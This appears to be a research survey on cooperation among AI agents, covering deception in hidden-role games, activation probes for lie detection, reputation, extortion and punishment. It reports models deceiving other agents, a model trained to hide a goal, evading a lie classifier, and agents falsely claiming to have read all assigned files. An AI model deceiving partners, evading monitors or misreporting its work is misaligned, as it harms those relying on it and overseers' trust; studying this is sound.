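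*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) separates the skills better with a simpler game, in which a mafioso and a detective each try to convince a villager that the other is guilty, and the detective knows the truth. Ten models played 14,000 games. With Grok 3 Mini as the villager, the honest side won 85.7% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4, it won 50.6% of the time, no better than with random voting. So even in 2025, not all language models were poor at detecting deception.

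Costa and Vicente describe the mafioso's chance of winning, p, with the formula

p/(1 − p) = e^(v(m − d)),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If m exceeds d by 1, the mafioso wins 73% of games when v is 1 and 88% when v is 2. If d exceeds m by 1, these figures become 27% and 12%. A more attentive villager thus helps the honest side only if the detective is more convincing than the mafioso.

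This makes disclosure a useful skill, and some models were surprisingly bad at it. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games as detective, while Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role at all in 69.9% of its games.

Language models may also be harder to catch than people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people. GPT-4 Turbo read each transcript and tried to name the two mafia members. In the agents' games, it found at least one of them 52.3% of the time and both 8.1% of the time. In the human games, the rates were 58.6% and 12.6%.

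This is weak evidence, because there were few games and the pattern reversed in those that lasted four days. The human games also had slightly fewer players, which made guessing easier and explains part of the gap. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and the humans' only 6, so the detector may simply have had more text to sort through. Both models are also much less capable than today's.

Newer models seem to deceive differently. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 agents as all the players. In the game, impostors secretly kill crewmates who are trying to finish tasks. Of the deceptive statements, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and only 2.2% were falsehoods. Equivocation was more common in games where players expelled more suspects, but it didn't help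 impostors win.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a three-dimensional version of the game, tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and analysed six of them in detail. Equivocation made up at most 1% of each model's deceptive acts, while false claims made up 29–51%. Most of the rest were physical, such as pretending to work on a task. Ahn and colleagues suggest that impostors who can deceive through their actions have less need to be vague. The two studies also classified deception differently, so the change in models may explain only part of the contrast.

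### Training one skill without the other

Lying and detecting lies both require working out what someone else believes, so training either skill may improve the other. *Deceptively simple* reports an experiment in which 51 people took turns stating true or false opinions while the others judged them. Those whose lies were harder to spot were also better at spotting lies, with a correlation of 0.35. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) repeated this with 75 people and found a correlation of 0.47. Two earlier studies without live interaction had found no link. The correlations could also reflect practice at both skills, so they don't show that training one would improve the other.

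Among the 12 models in the three-dimensional game, those that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. But both roles also require navigating and completing or faking tasks, so general ability may explain the correlation. In the simpler Mafia game, where only talking mattered, the models were more specialised.

Ahn and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 2,200 examples of correct votes against impostors. Against two stronger impostor models, the share of impostors voted out rose from 19% to 38% and from 13% to 31%. Against the weakest, it fell from 44% to 31%. Each comparison used only 16 games. The trained model played only as a crewmate, so the experiment doesn't show whether it also became a better liar.

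The choice of training material probably matters. *AVCORP* (2026) pairs examples of deceptive tactics with reasoning about what the players believe, to train detectors. A developer could use the same examples to train a model to lie. Training a separate classifier that only outputs a suspicion score is safer, because it can't write messages. But an exploiter with a copy of the classifier could still rewrite a lie until it scores low enough.

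### Reading a model's activations

A classifier can also use information that a liar's partner never sees. Each layer of a language model produces lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can record these activations while the model makes statements it has reason to believe are true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations.

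Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, demonstrated the advantage with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. The visible text gave no clue which denial was the lie. A probe detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. At that accuracy, any loss between about 0.2 and 64 in the earlier example would make lying unprofitable while leaving honest cooperation worthwhile, but no loss would do both with human judges.

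Other results are less impressive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested several detectors on models prompted to lie and on models trained to lie. For detectors that used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers, typical accuracy fell from 81–85% on the prompted lies to 50–65% on the trained ones, where guessing would score 50%. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in an influential earlier study. Correcting the error lowered the share of lies that the study's probe detected from 96% to 73%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

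Hollinsworth and colleagues then trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on seven of the same trained models, plus one of their own. They measured how often a probe rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer; guessing would score 50%. The probes scored between 90% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, just over 80% on two, and 63% on one. However, asking each model if it had been truthful and comparing how likely it was to answer "yes" or "no" worked about as well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models trained to lie often admit it readily, which makes them an easy test.

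Probe results also depend on what a model believes at the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. A probe detected 94% of its false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, with whom the model behaved normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is serving free users.

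A developer or hosting company can use probes because it has access to the activations. An agent dealing with a stranger usually sees only the stranger's messages. Downloading the stranger's model wouldn't be enough, because activations also depend on the stranger's private instructions. The stranger's host could run a probe and share the score, but the host may be working for the liar. Access to activations might also reveal honest agents' private information, such as the lowest price they would accept. Probes therefore help companies supervise their own agents more than they help cooperators deal with strangers.

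### Lies that nobody assigned

Mafia and Werewolf require some players to deceive, so these games measure how well models can lie, not how often they choose to. The two may be only weakly related. Across 12 models, Ahn and colleagues found almost no relationship between success as an impostor and honesty under pressure on a separate test.

Assigned lies can also be easier to detect than spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested probes on two Llama models. On the same measure Hollinsworth and colleagues used, the probes scored 90–100% for lies the models told under instruction but 53–72% for lies they told spontaneously. A detector that works well in a hidden-role game may therefore do much worse on a deployed agent.

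However, a fraudster can assign a deployed agent the role of liar, just as a hidden-role game does. These games are therefore evidence of how dangerous an exploiter's agent could be, but not of what an ordinary business's agent will do by default.

Games that don't assign a liar are better evidence of how models behave by default. The models that Shi and colleagues tested broke more than half of their public promises without being told to lie. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents chose between four rooms. Three rooms held food, worth 2 points to an agent that had the room to itself and less if agents shared. An agent that entered the fourth, the "death room", lost a point. One agent knew which room that was and could warn the others or keep quiet.

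The informed agent acted deceptively in 73% of runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures count staying silent as deception. Grok usually stayed silent, while the two Claude models mostly proposed the death room to another agent. Outright false statements were rare, so a detector that looked only for them would have missed most of the deception.

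Honest warnings often failed too. Agents that questioned a warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that didn't, so misplaced suspicion can evidently do as much harm as gullibility.

When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew the location, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also believed the warnings, and the share of honest runs in which someone entered the death room fell from 88% to under 1%. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal substantially reduced deception only in Claude Opus 5, from 100% to 76%.

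Four Bridges is still a game, and its instructions told agents to maximise their scores and described the informed agent's knowledge as secret, so models might behave better when real people could get hurt. But Casey and colleagues also cite a study in which agents had the ordinary task of reviewing a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and they usually concealed this or claimed to have read everything.

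Developers can make agents more honest, but this may disadvantage the agents' owners. In a version of Four Bridges with Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent, adjusting the model's activations reduced deception from 86% of runs to none, and honesty training reduced it to 6%. But the informed agent had a food room to itself in only 27% of runs after the adjustment and 37% after the training, down from 80%, partly because the other agents responded faster and could act on its warnings first. The adjusted model gave longer warnings, and no agent entered the death room. The trained model's warnings were shorter and the others doubted them more often, and at least one agent still entered the death room in 22% of runs.

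## Recognising partners, remembering them and tracking reputation

An agent that can't tell whether a partner is lying can look at what the partner has done before. Two kinds of cooperation depend on this. In direct reciprocity, which Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton analysed in 1981, an agent helps partners that have helped it. In indirect reciprocity, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled in 1998, it helps partners that have helped others. A cooperator that follows either rule and withholds help from all other partners is a reciprocator. It has to know who its partner is and what that partner has done, either from its own memory or from other agents.

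### How much an agent needs to know

Direct reciprocity is worthwhile only if partners are likely enough to meet again. In the donation game, the chance of another round, δ, must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit, as Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023) state in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*. In the earlier tit-for-tat example, this threshold is one third.

The same ratio applies to strangers. Suppose almost every agent is a reciprocator, which helps unless it knows its partner is an exploiter. If w is the chance of knowing a partner's record, reciprocators average 2 per meeting and exploiters average 3(1 − w), so reciprocators do better if w is above one third. Their lead, 3w − 1, rises from −1 with no records to 2 with complete records. Better records therefore pass the gap test in this example. An exploiter that never helps has little use for records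 unless it can choose its victims, as in the recognition example.

An agent can't use what it remembers about a partner it doesn't recognise. If two agents have a 60% chance of meeting again but recognise each other only half the time, the chance that they meet again and recognise each other is 30%, and each gains more by exploiting the other than by cooperating.

Reciprocators also need to forgive, because one mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. But if they forgive too often, their partners gain by refusing to help. When δ is 0.9, a reciprocator in the donation game can help after up to 63% of refusals without making refusal the better choice for its partner.

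Agents that learn by copying others also need some memory of payoffs. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations in which helping gave the recipient three times what the helper gave up. Agents cooperated 52% of the time if they compared average payoffs before copying, but 37% if they compared only the latest round, in which an exploiter may have done well by chance. Remembering two or three recent payoffs worked almost as well as knowing the average.

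### Memory in pairs and in groups

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, simulated how memory evolves in populations of ten agents playing repeated public goods games. An agent gave up 1 to contribute, and each contribution produced 1.2, which the players in that game shared equally. All the agents began by remembering only the last round, but mutations could lengthen or shorten their memories.

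When the agents played in pairs, memory and cooperation rose together. Exploitative strategies were more common at first, but cooperative ones soon overtook them, and the average payoff rose at least fivefold. When all ten agents played in a single game, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation. In simulations where Stewart and Plotkin penalised memory, agents in small games evolved moderate memories and cooperation rose less.

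The result for pairs suggests that a longer memory helps cooperators more than defectors. It lets a cooperator catch a partner that cheats only occasionally and punish it by withholding help. A defector has no help to withhold, so it gains little from remembering a partner's occasional kindness.

In a large group, withholding help from a cheat also hurts the other members. If one agent in a pair stops contributing, its partner loses 0.6. In a group of ten, the cheat loses only 0.12, and so does each of the eight innocent members, who may mistake this for cheating and stop contributing too. Cheating is also more tempting in the larger group, because an agent gets back only 0.12 of each unit it contributes, compared with 0.6 in a pair.

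The group of ten was an extreme case because it contained the whole population. Stewart and Plotkin showed that if the population is much larger than the group, some strategies can keep cooperation stable even in very large groups. The problem also disappears if agents can target only the cheat, for example by refusing to trade with it. Memory should therefore be more useful in markets, where agents mostly deal in pairs, than in managing a shared resource.

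### Extortion with a one-round memory

Even when only two agents interact, a good memory doesn't protect an agent from extortion. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that an extortioner needs to remember only the last round, even against an opponent that remembers more. The donation game illustrates how this works.

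Suppose an agent never helps after a refusal, and helps 60% of the time after its partner has helped. Each time the partner helps, it gives up 1 unit of payoff and gets back 1.8 on average, so it does best by always helping. The next table shows the average payoffs per round in a long relationship with a partner that always helps.

| Chance that the agent returns help | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
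|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The limit is again one third. If the agent returns help less often than that, the partner does better by refusing.

An adaptive partner, which keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own payoff, will therefore tend to learn to act in the extortioner's favour. Press and Dyson simulated such partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, varying how easily the partners could change different parts of their strategies, and the extortioner always reached its maximum payoff.

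A longer memory would not help the partner, because the extortioner's next move depends only on the last round. Press and Dyson proved that whatever strategy the partner uses, some strategy with a one-round memory would give both players the same scores.

A partner that understands what the extortioner is doing can also refuse to help, even though this hurts both of them, in the hope of getting better terms. This works only if the extortioner can change its strategy. If the extortioner is an AI agent whose owner has fixed its policy and stopped paying attention, the partner only loses money by resisting.

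The same mathematics can also support cooperation. An agent that always returns help, and helps two-thirds of the time after a refusal, gives its partner exactly 2 per round whatever the partner does. In an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press suggested that two players who both understood this could make a treaty in which each keeps the other's score at the level of full cooperation and lowers it only if its own score falls.

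### Why extortioners rarely take over

Extortion does badly when successful strategies spread through a population, because extortioners increasingly meet each other. Two extortioners that return help only 60% of the time soon stop helping and get a payoff of 0 each, while two reciprocators get 2 each.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that evolution favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations, extortioners could break up a group of pure defectors, but more cooperative strategies then replaced them. Generous strategies do well in these larger populations, and *From extortion to generosity* (2013) reports that this also holds against opponents with longer memories. Unconditional helpers are the exception, because extortioners can exploit them. With the 60% extortioner above,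 a mixed population settles at one extortioner for every two unconditional helpers.

Extortioners would do better if they could recognise each other, cooperate among themselves and extort only outsiders. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to counter the recognition. But such recognition can emerge without anyone designing it. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, studied 164 strategies and trained some new ones. Some of the trained strategies developed "handshakes", sequences of moves that identify their own kind, and used them to resist invasion.

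Knight and colleagues also found that players with long memories did well in populations. This is compatible with Press and Dyson's proof, which concerns one opponent at a time. A long memory lets an agent tell its opponents apart and treat each one differently.

Extortion is a greater threat when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts learned to extort them and in one case took over 90% of the surplus. A large platform whose agent rarely changes its policy might gain a similar advantage over customers' agents that adapt after every deal.

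Experiments with people have given mixed results on whether extortion earns more than generosity. In the experiment with 60 students described earlier, Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion earned less because people refused to cooperate fully. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite, and suggests that the students may have had too little opportunity to learn. If so, AI agents that learn over thousands of rounds may give in to extortion more readily than the students did.

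### Language models and their partners' records

*CoopEval* compared direct and indirect reciprocity among AI agents. It used five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them in two versions. The agents played four social dilemmas and were told to maximise their own points. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents could see the last three rounds. In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff if everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

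| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no records | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A new partner each round, with the partner's record | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of the partner's earlier partners as well | 0.23 |

Changing partners nearly halved the score, although in theory records can sustain cooperation just as repetition can. The score was slightly lower with the second kind of record, though with only four games the difference may be due to chance. In theory this record should have helped, because it can show whether a partner refused to help a cooperator or an exploiter.

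The models didn't seem to use the records as reciprocators would. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. They also cooperated more when the chance of another round was lower, which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

Tewolde, one of the researchers, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents may struggle to turn a record into a decision, and that they had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. Newer models may be better at this. The longer records might also work better as summaries than as lists of past moves.

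The results allow a rough check on whether repetition helps cooperators more. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated in single rounds, where it scored −0.13, about 0.20 below the average. With repetition, it was only 0.09 below. But GPT-4o also made mistakes unrelated to generosity, such as choosing at random to be unpredictable, so its score isn't a clean measure of how cooperators fare.

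When the researchers simulated competition in the repeated games, with more successful models spreading through the population, the average score rose to 0.99, compared with 0.02 in single rounds. They couldn't run the same simulation for reputation.

### Helping everyone or only cooperators

A developer could also build AI agents that help others without expecting anything back. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) compare two kinds of AI agent in populations that mix them with people. "Samaritan" agents help everyone, while "discriminatory" agents help only people who cooperate. People play single rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and sometimes copy others, but the AI agents never change their behaviour.

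In the donation game, a person who cooperates gains 2 from meeting either a Samaritan or a discriminatory agent. An exploiter gains 3 from a Samaritan agent and nothing from a discriminatory one. Cooperators therefore earn 1 less than exploiters however many Samaritan agents there are, but they earn more than exploiters when discriminatory agents make up over a third of the population.

Even so, Samaritan agents sometimes produce more cooperation, because people copy them. The table shows the share of people who eventually cooperate in the donation game, calculated from Booker and colleagues' equations for very large populations. The number β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs when deciding whom to copy.

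| β | 20% Samaritan agents | 40% Samaritan agents | 20% discriminatory agents | 40% discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 39% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

When β is 0.1, an exploiter has a 48% chance of copying a helper whose payoff is 1 lower, so the Samaritan agents' example spreads easily. When β is 5, the chance is under 1%. Companies that choose AI agents by their earnings probably respond strongly to payoffs, so Samaritan agents would have little influence on them.

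The model is somewhat unfair to discriminatory agents. Because these agents refuse to help exploiters, it assumes that an exploiter never sees one help anybody. In reality, the exploiter might watch one help someone else and draw the right conclusion. However, the main analysis favours these agents by assuming that they recognise cooperators perfectly.

Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) published a later version of the model in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*. They found more cooperation when people could tell AI agents from humans and ignored the AI agents' payoffs. This makes sense for Samaritan agents, whose low payoffs would otherwise discourage people from copying them.

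### Inferring a partner's character

An agent that helps only cooperators has to work out who they are, often from a few observations. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that does this by considering why its partners act as they do. It values a partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner is the same kind of agent. In the donation game, it helps if 3 times this belief is more than 1, which is when the belief is above one third. The belief starts at one half, so the agent begins by helping.

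The same act can support different conclusions depending on what happened before it. If Alice refuses to help Bob at their first meeting, Bob infers that she is probably selfish. If she refuses after Bob has refused to help her, she may only be reciprocating, so Bob remains unsure. A simple record of how often Alice had refused would not show this difference.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the new agent in simulated populations against selfish agents and agents that help everyone. The costs and benefits changed every round, so no agent could rely on a rule for one particular game. The new agent became the most common type once pairs met at least three times. It also succeeded when agents never met twice, if enough of them could observe each other's behaviour. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it did better than tit-for-tat and an extortion strategy under most conditions.

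However, the selfish agents in these tests considered only the current round. A more patient exploiter could earn a good reputation by helping while the stakes were low, then cheat when there was a lot to gain. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect an agent that merely looks like a cooperator to reveal itself after defecting a few times, but the exploiter may gain enough from a single large theft.

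### New names and false ratings

An exploiter can also escape its record by starting again under a new name. If it can do this freely, nobody ever knows that it has cheated before, and w falls to zero. An exploiter would have gained from doing this with the models in *CoopEval*, which treated a partner with no history better than one that had just cooperated, and far better than one that had just defected. But agents in that experiment lacked a history only in the first round, so the models may simply have treated partners better at the start than they did later.

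Communities can protect themselves by making newcomers earn trust. If a newcomer to the donation game must help four times before anyone helps it, an exploiter gives up 4 to gain 3, so it no longer benefits from taking a new name. An honest newcomer also gives up 4, but recovers this in two rounds of mutual help. Its four acts of help are worth 12 to those who receive them, unlike a wasteful signal, which benefits no one.

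This depends on agents learning about cheating quickly. If an exploiter can cheat five partners before its record shows the cheating, it gains 15, and newcomers would have to help 16 times to make cheating unprofitable. Few honest agents with a single task would do that. Attaching the record to the agent's owner partly avoids this problem, because others can immediately trust a new agent whose owner has a good record.

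False ratings distort records without removing them. Suppose reciprocators know a partner's record 60% of the time, so that they average 2 and exploiters average 1.2. If fake praise hides half of the bad records, exploiters average 2.1, more than reciprocators. Exploiters could also smear reciprocators. If a fifth of reciprocators' partners wrongly believe that they are exploiters, the reciprocators' average falls to 1.6.

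Smears can also damage the reputations of agents that believe them, because a reciprocator that turns away a smeared partner looks like an exploiter to anyone who knows the partner's true record. This may be why Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agents were much more sensitive to errors in observation than to errors in action. When everyone could watch every interaction, cooperation survived even if agents accidentally did the wrong thing more than 20% of the time, because all the observers saw the same mistake. But selfish agents won once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions, because observers then disagreed about who deserved help. Those errors were random, and a deliberate liar could presumably do more damage with fewer false reports.

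An exploiter with several identities can give each one a record of real cooperation, without lying, by having them help each other. This also leaves them better off as a group. To detect this, a partner has to check who received the help and who helped those recipients. The fullest records in *CoopEval* contained this kind of information, but the models did no better with them.

Linking every identity to its owner would expose such rings and make bad records harder to escape. But permanent records also help coercers. Their threats are easier to believe if they have a public history of carrying them out, and they can look up which targets have given in before.

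## Punishing those who do not cooperate

An agent can respond to a cheat by refusing to help it, but in a group this also hurts members who did nothing wrong. Costly punishment, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's, can target the cheat alone. For example, a customer might spend an afternoon pursuing a complaint against a dishonest seller.

### The public goods game

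Most experiments on punishment use a public goods game, often with four players. Each player gets 20 tokens per round and chooses how many to contribute to a common project. Every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes g tokens, in a group that contributes G in total, therefore earns

20 − g + 0.4G.

Each contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but costs the contributor 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

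In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played this game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. When punishment was available, players saw what each member had contributed and could then buy punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

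| | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Same group throughout, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Same group throughout, last round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| **New group each round, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **New group each round, last round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available, before anyone had been punished, so players evidently expected it. In groups that stayed together, players punished for contributing fewer than 20 tokens raised their contributions in the next round 89% of the time.

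Players who cared only about money would never have punished strangers they were unlikely to meet again. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter reported a similar contrast in groups whose members never met twice, and they attributed the punishment to anger. In the earlier paper, they asked people to imagine meeting a player who contributed 2 tokens when the others contributed 14 to 18. People rated their anger at an average of 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. An AI agent would need some other reason to punish, such as its training or its owner's instructions.

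### Who pays for punishment

Suppose each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. If three contributors each give a free rider 2 points, its payoff falls from 44 to 26, which is less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. Each contributor's payoff falls from 24 to 22.

But a contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two keeps 24 tokens, and the free rider still loses the 12 it gained by not contributing. So each contributor would rather let the others punish, and if all three do this, nobody punishes the free rider. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which arises because punishment is itself a public good that anyone can benefit from without helping to provide.

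One solution is to punish those who fail to punish. If every member expects this, each has a reason to do its share, and punishment may rarely be necessary. However, the same method can enforce almost any rule, including a harmful one. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. A price-fixing ring could punish members that cut their prices and members that failed to retaliate against them.

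### When contributors are the targets

Free riders can punish too. Antisocial punishment means paying to punish someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) measured it by running the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The table shows average contributions in seven of the cities.

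| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment increased contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. Players punished free riders to a fairly similar extent everywhere, but antisocial punishment varied widely. In some cities, players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

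Higher contributions also have to make up for the tokens lost to punishment. In Boston, the extra 8.7 tokens were worth 5.2 to each player, since raising the average contribution by one token raises the average payoff by 0.6. Each punishment point takes a total of 4 tokens from the punisher and the player punished. The option to punish therefore left players in Boston better off only if they assigned fewer than 1.3 points each per round, on average. In Athens, there was no gain to offset the losses.

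Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was harsher in societies where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law, including courts, police and contract enforcement, was weaker. Societies that disapproved more strongly of such behaviour also punished free riders more, but the rule of law was not significantly related to how much they did so. With only 15 countries in the sample, other national differences could explain these patterns.

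Revenge probably accounts for some antisocial punishment. Players punished high contributors more after being punished themselves, although they didn't know who had punished them. Antisocial punishment may also have made ordinary punishment less effective. Low contributors responded less to punishment in cities where antisocial punishment was common, perhaps because contributing more would not have protected them from being punished.

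The correlation between antisocial punishment and low contributions doesn't show which causes the other. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) varied how common cooperation was in a Prisoner's Dilemma and found that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. This makes it less likely that low cooperation causes antisocial punishment, and more likely that antisocial punishment reduces cooperation.

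Even where antisocial punishment is common, its effect depends on the task. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in southern Europe. In the standard game, antisocial punishment hurt cooperation. In a version where the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received, the option to punish raised contributions and welfare substantially, and players punished less. A chain of AI agents in which one careless member can ruin the result may be more like the second game.

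### Whether punishing pays

People who punish others may not do well themselves. In 2008 Anna Dreber, David Rand and colleagues reported an experiment in which pairs of people played repeated games and could cooperate, defect or pay to punish. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average payoffs, and the players who earned the most tended not to punish. They usually responded to defection by defecting, whereas punishment sometimes led to repeated retaliation that hurt both players.

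Bad luck may explain part of this pattern, since a player who meets a defector earns less and has more reason to punish. The result is also less relevant to groups, because in a pair a player can already target a defector by refusing to cooperate, so paying to punish adds little.

Earlier evolutionary models had shown that punishment could promote cooperation, but in those models contributors could punish free riders and not the reverse. In 2011, Rand and Martin Nowak let every type of agent punish every other type, in a public goods game that agents could also decline to join. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and evolution favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions.

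Strategies spread when they do better than their rivals. An agent that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 gains 2 points relative to that rival, whichever of them contributed more. Rand and Nowak concluded that punishment is mainly a self-interested way to protect oneself against competitors.

### Longer games, shared punishment and limits on targets

Defenders of punishment can point out that its costs come early and its benefits later. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. By the last round, they earned about 20% more if the group stayed together and about 10% more if its members changed every round. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment clearly raised earnings in the longer game. Once players expect free-riding to be punished, groups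 seldom have to pay for punishment.

But a longer game helps only if contributions rise. In about half of the 16 cities, they stayed near their initial level for all ten rounds. Where that level was low, more rounds might only have prolonged the losses.

Another reply is that groups can punish collectively. Under pool punishment, members pay into a fund that fines offenders, much as taxpayers fund a police force. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012) compared this with peer punishment, in which members punish each other directly. In some groups, members who contributed to the project but didn't support punishment had to pay the same fine as free riders. Fining them usually cost more under peer punishment, whereas a single tax covered it under pool punishment. Most players in these groups chose the pool.

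Players in that experiment could decide which actions to punish but couldn't single out a person, which left little room for revenge. Herrmann and colleagues see antisocial punishment as one reason modern societies leave punishment to the state. But whoever controls the fund can misuse it. In the bribery experiment described earlier, giving leaders more power reduced contributions.

Groups can also restrict who can be punished. In a 2009 study, Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let groups vote on whether members could punish low contributors, high contributors or both. No group ever allowed punishing high contributors. Most eventually allowed punishing low contributors, and this produced high contributions and high earnings. But the players were American students, and groups in places with more antisocial punishment might vote differently.

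A rule that protects high contributors from punishment conflicts with the earlier solution to the second-order problem, because it exempts a member who contributes everything but never punishes. If others punish this member to make it do its share of the punishing, their actions will also appear in the records as antisocial punishment. Evaluators therefore need to know why an agent punished, as well as how much its target contributed.

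### Punishment among language models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether language-model agents would choose to join a group with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and in each round every agent chose between that group and one without sanctions. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally within each group. In the group with sanctions, agents could pay 1 token to take 3 tokens from another member or to give that member 1. The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

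| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

Not all of the reasoning models free-rode. With medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and contributed about half of its tokens, regardless of what happened. The o1-preview figures come from a single run, and all of these models are far less capable than today's. Because each run used copies of one model, the experiment doesn't show whether o1-mini would have joined the group with sanctions if it had seen more cooperative agents doing well there.

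In a similar experiment with people in 2006, almost 93% had chosen the group with sanctions by the end. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, but every language model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o hardly punished and earned 48.1 tokens per round. Llama contributed 5 tokens more on average but earned 46.8, apparently because its agents destroyed some of the gains by punishing each other. The difference in earnings is small compared with the variation between Llama's runs.

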